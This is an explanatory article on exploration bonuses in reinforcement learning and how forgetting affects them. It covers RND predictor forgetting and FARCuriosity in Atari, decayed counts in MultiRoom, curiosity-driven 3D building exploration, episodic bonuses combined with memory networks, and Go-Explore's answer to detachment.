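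The error at the starting cell kept falling when episodes lasted 200 steps, but rose when the agent was never reset. It also rose when Hwang and colleagues began with a 10-step episode and made each later one 10 steps longer. By the end, an episode lasted about 4,500 steps, so the predictor trained on about that many other observations before it trained on the starting cell again. The agent moved at random, so its choices can't explain the difference.

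As agents learn to survive, their episodes get longer. In the Atari game Jamesbond, every episode starts with the same frame, and the player can't go back to it. RND's reward for that frame kept rising over training, even though the agent saw it in every episode.

Hwang and colleagues also recorded one episode after 20 million frames and used later versions of the predictor to compute rewards for the moments just before the agent died. The rewards were lower at 60 million frames and higher again at 100 million. By then the agent was reaching the ocean more often, and learning its different background and new enemies may have made the predictor forget earlier scenes.

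### Counts that fade too fast

To measure the harm, Hwang and colleagues needed to control the rate of forgetting, so they switched to the count bonus 1/√N and applied a forgetting factor to the counts. The task, MultiRoom-N6, has six rooms connected by doors, with a goal in the last room. The layout changes every episode, and an episode lasts up to 120 steps. The agent sees a 7-by-7 patch of the grid, and the counts track these patches rather than locations. Reaching the goal at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/120.

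The agent never learned the task without a bonus. With counts that did not decay, it reached an average reward of about 0.6 within 10 million steps. It did worse with a forgetting factor of 0.9995 and scored almost nothing with 0.999. Hwang and colleagues conclude that losing "a mere 0.1%" per iteration dramatically harms performance.

The size of that loss depends on what an iteration is, which the paper doesn't define, even in its appendix. Its formula adds 1 to a count if the agent sees the patch "at that time", which suggests one iteration per time step. In that case the loss is large, because a visit loses half its weight in 693 steps and over 99 percent in 40 full-length episodes. If an iteration were instead one training update, which covers 4,096 steps in the paper's Atari experiments, the half-life would be about 2.8 million steps.

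If the decay factor of 0.999 applies at every step, the agent may have failed because familiar patches kept too much of their bonus. A patch that appears once every 120 steps would keep a bonus of about 0.34 indefinitely, whereas with an ordinary count its bonus would fall to about 0.0035 over 10 million steps. A new patch has a bonus of 1, which is nearly 300 times the familiar patch's bonus without forgetting but only about three times with it. Bonuses that recover can keep an agent in familiar territory, and the goal here is outside that territory.

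The test used three runs per setting on a single task. It is good evidence that fading records can ruin exploration, but it doesn't show that neural predictors fade at these rates.

### Separate predictors for separate places

The remedy of Hwang and colleagues, FARCuriosity, trains a different RND predictor for each part of the world, so that learning about one part doesn't overwrite another. It works much like the regions in the 2007 robot of Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, but without storing every example:

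1. If the current error is more than ten times its running average in this part of the world, the agent stores its predictor, together with the current observation, and starts a new one. It skips this step if the observation is already fairly similar to a stored one.
2. If the current observation almost exactly matches a stored one, the agent puts away its current predictor and brings back the one stored with the match.
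3. The store holds 800 predictors. When it is full, a new one replaces the one the agent has gone longest without using.

In Jamesbond, the reward for the opening frame now rose briefly, then stayed almost level. The table gives average scores after 100 million frames for six of the 16 Atari games tested.

| Game | No bonus | RND | FARCuriosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamesbond | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
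| Frostbite | 1,445 | 2,282 | 9,392 |
| River Raid | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| Wizard of Wor | 7,392 | 6,123 | 5,782 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 210 | 0 |
| Tennis | 7.8 | −5.1 | −8.0 |

FARCuriosity averaged 0.91 over the middle half of its scores, compared with 0.68 for RND and 0.69 with no bonus, on a scale where 1 is human performance. The gains came mostly in games whose scenes look very different from one another. Games with a nearly fixed picture, like Tennis, have few distinct scenes to separate.

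The drawback of splitting is that a new predictor has learned nothing, so familiar scenes can look new to it. Lowering the splitting threshold from ten times the average error to five times cut the Jamesbond score by about half. The smaller differences between games may also be due to chance, since each average comes from three runs. In Freeway, the method never split, yet it scored 25.1 to RND's 21.3.

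### Circling in realistic buildings

A predictor can also give too much reward for places the agent has already visited, because it has not yet learned to predict them. In *Remember to be Curious*, Goli, Kerr and colleagues (2026) found this with agents exploring three-dimensional scans of real buildings. They explain that the intrinsic curiosity module learns too slowly to make a room familiar within one episode, so an agent can keep going back there for reward. Their agents with this module ended up spinning in place or stuck against walls and furniture.

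They replaced the predictor with a model of the scene that updates at every step. It represents the building as a cloud of small coloured blobs, adding one for each pixel of a new camera image. When the agent moves, the model renders a predicted view from the new position. The agent gets a reward of 0.5 if the real view differs enough from the predicted one, and a tiny penalty otherwise. The comparison uses blurred, shrunken images so that errors in fine detail don't earn the reward.

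After 110 million training steps, the agent explored 100 buildings it had never seen, using only an ordinary camera. In 1,024 steps it saw 74.9 percent of the surfaces it could reach. The best earlier method in the comparison saw 74.6 percent with a depth sensor and 68.9 percent without one. The agent's lead over the version with a depth sensor was wider after 256 steps, at 56.5 percent to 52.7 percent. In a second set of buildings, the agent saw 82.4 percent by the end, while the earlier method saw 81.2 percent with a depth sensor and 77.9 percent without one.

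When Goli and colleagues limited the scene model to the last 64 images, the agent mostly wandered near its starting point. This is closer to true forgetting than the curiosity module's failure, and a more useful comparison because the type of model stayed the same.

A lasting record can also make exploration harder, because once the agent has seen everything nearby, it may have to walk back through familiar rooms for no reward before it finds an unexplored branch. During part of the training, Goli and colleagues replaced up to 20 percent of the agent's moves with random ones to get it through these stretches. The agent also needed its own memory of the episode, since the scene model only computed rewards during training. Agents that could look back over only a few images explored less.

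### A bonus for an agent without memory

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* separates the two kinds of memory more cleanly. The August 2026 study combined exploration bonuses with six network designs, one of which had no memory of earlier steps. The bonuses used their own record of the episode, which the agent's network could not read.

In one task, the agent had to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sent it back to the start, and the path stayed the same throughout the episode. In another, it saw an object near the start, walked down a corridor, and had to choose the matching object at a junction, where guessing would succeed half the time. The table shows success rates with and without E3B, a bonus for observations unlike those earlier in the episode. GRU, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet are networks that carry a summary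 of the past from step to step.

| Network | Path, no bonus | Path, E3B | Matching, no bonus | Matching, E3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

On the path task, the bonus lowered the memoryless agent's success from 0.062 to 0.002. It made the agent try more positions, but the agent could not remember which steps had sent it back. In the matching task, the bonus probably helped the agent reach the junction more reliably, but it still had to guess once there. Agents that could remember a long path gained most on the path task, while remembering one object was enough for the matching task.

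The bonus made no real difference in a third task, where the agent had to repeat a dictated sequence, because there was nothing to explore. When the task rewarded each step of progress along the invisible path, the bonus lowered RetNet's success rate from 75 percent to 61 percent. With ten runs per combination, these results are better supported than most in this area, but they cover only small tasks and one learning algorithm.

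### Losing the way back to the frontier

An agent can also forget a route. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call the result detachment. They describe intrinsic reward as a "consumable resource" because visiting a place uses up its novelty.

In their example, an agent starts each episode between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, then wanders by chance into the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still holds plenty of intrinsic reward, but the agent has already used up the reward along the path to it. Training in the east maze has also probably erased what the agent's network had learned about how to get there. In the twenty-room maze, an agent that had learned the first ten doors and then forgotten them would choose all ten correctly at random only about once in a million tries.

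Detachment happens when an agent has both used up the reward and lost the route. Even with the reward used up, an agent that keeps a complete map and plans with it, like Strehl and Littman's, still values the far end of the west maze and goes back.

A decayed count would let the reward grow back and give the agent a reason to return west, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the process could then repeat indefinitely. The agent would relearn the way into the west maze, drift back east and forget the west again. A large store of past experience could in theory prevent this, but only if it kept data about the abandoned frontier until the agent needed it.

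Their algorithm, Go-Explore, stores the frontier explicitly. It groups similar game screens into cells and keeps an archive of every cell it has reached, along with a way to get there. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones, such as those it has rarely visited. Every cell keeps some chance of being picked.
2. It returns to that cell without exploring on the way, either by restoring a saved state of the game or by repeating the stored actions.
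3. It explores from there, for example with 100 random actions.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive, and replaces a stored route if it has found a better one.

Returning to the frontier before exploring also avoids what Ecoffet and colleagues call derailment, in which random exploratory moves knock an agent off course on the way there. If each move has a 5 percent chance of being random, an agent has only a 0.6 percent chance of making 100 moves in a row without a random one.

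*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) reports that the archive raised the best score under the same test conditions from 11,618 to 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, and in Pitfall! from 0 to 6,954. Because stored actions fail when a game behaves unpredictably, a second phase trained a network to reproduce the best routes despite random disturbances.

Restoring a saved state is rarely possible outside a simulator. A version that instead trained a policy to return to those states still scored 97,728 and 20,093 in the two games, but its cells used hand-picked information such as the player's position and room.

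These scores don't show how much of the gain came from preventing detachment, since Go-Explore also prevents derailment. In a simulated robot-arm task, an agent with a count bonus on the same cells found no task reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used to explore. Ecoffet and colleagues attribute that failure mainly to derailment. The agent discovered how to grasp the object but couldn't do it reliably.

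An agent that remembers every route can still have a limited range. *TopoExplore* (2026) gives an upper bound of 2T² + 2T + 1 reachable cells on a grid where the agent returns to the start every T steps and must walk to its chosen cell. For T = 100, the bound is 20,201 cells, and walking to a cell 60 steps away leaves only 40 steps for exploring. The limit disappears if the agent can restore a saved state instead of walking.

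### When forgetting is worth its cost

Forgetting helps when old records become wrong, as they did when a shortcut opened in Sutton's maze. In MultiRoom-N6 the layout changes, but doors and walls keep looking and working the same, so the old counts of patches never go out of date. Letting them decay does harm without a matching benefit. Similarly, when there are no changes, Garivier and Moulines' rule for choosing among shifting options sets the forgetting factor to exactly 1, which means no forgetting.

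Goli and colleagues' scene model has the opposite weakness because it gives the agent no particular reason to return to a room it has already seen, even though it would reward the agent for noticing that someone had rearranged the room. The researchers tested the model only in buildings where nothing moves.

Forgetting does more harm in deep tasks, because every familiar place that regains its bonus competes with the frontier. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an immediate bonus of 0.34 is worth as much as a bonus of 1 about 108 steps away, and an immediate bonus of 0.0035 is worth as much as a bonus of 1 about 560 steps away.

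Forgetting can still work when exploration must be deep, however. Never Give Up empties its episodic memory before every episode, and it did well in Pitfall!, where rewards are far apart. This works because the memory lasts for the whole episode. With a count that restarts each episode, a first visit earns a reward of 1 and a second earns 0.71, so the agent has a reason to keep moving. By contrast, in the MultiRoom example with a factor of 0.999, a familiar patch earns 0.34 and a second look straight afterwards still earns 0.32.

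A designer who chooses the decay rate for a count can calculate how the count will behave before training starts. A neural predictor's rate of forgetting depends instead on what else it trains on, and in Jamesbond the forgetting got worse as the agent got further into the game. Choosing a rate helps only if it suits how often the environment changes. By the rule of Garivier and Moulines, a decay factor of 0.999 suits a problem that changes about once every 62,500 plays.
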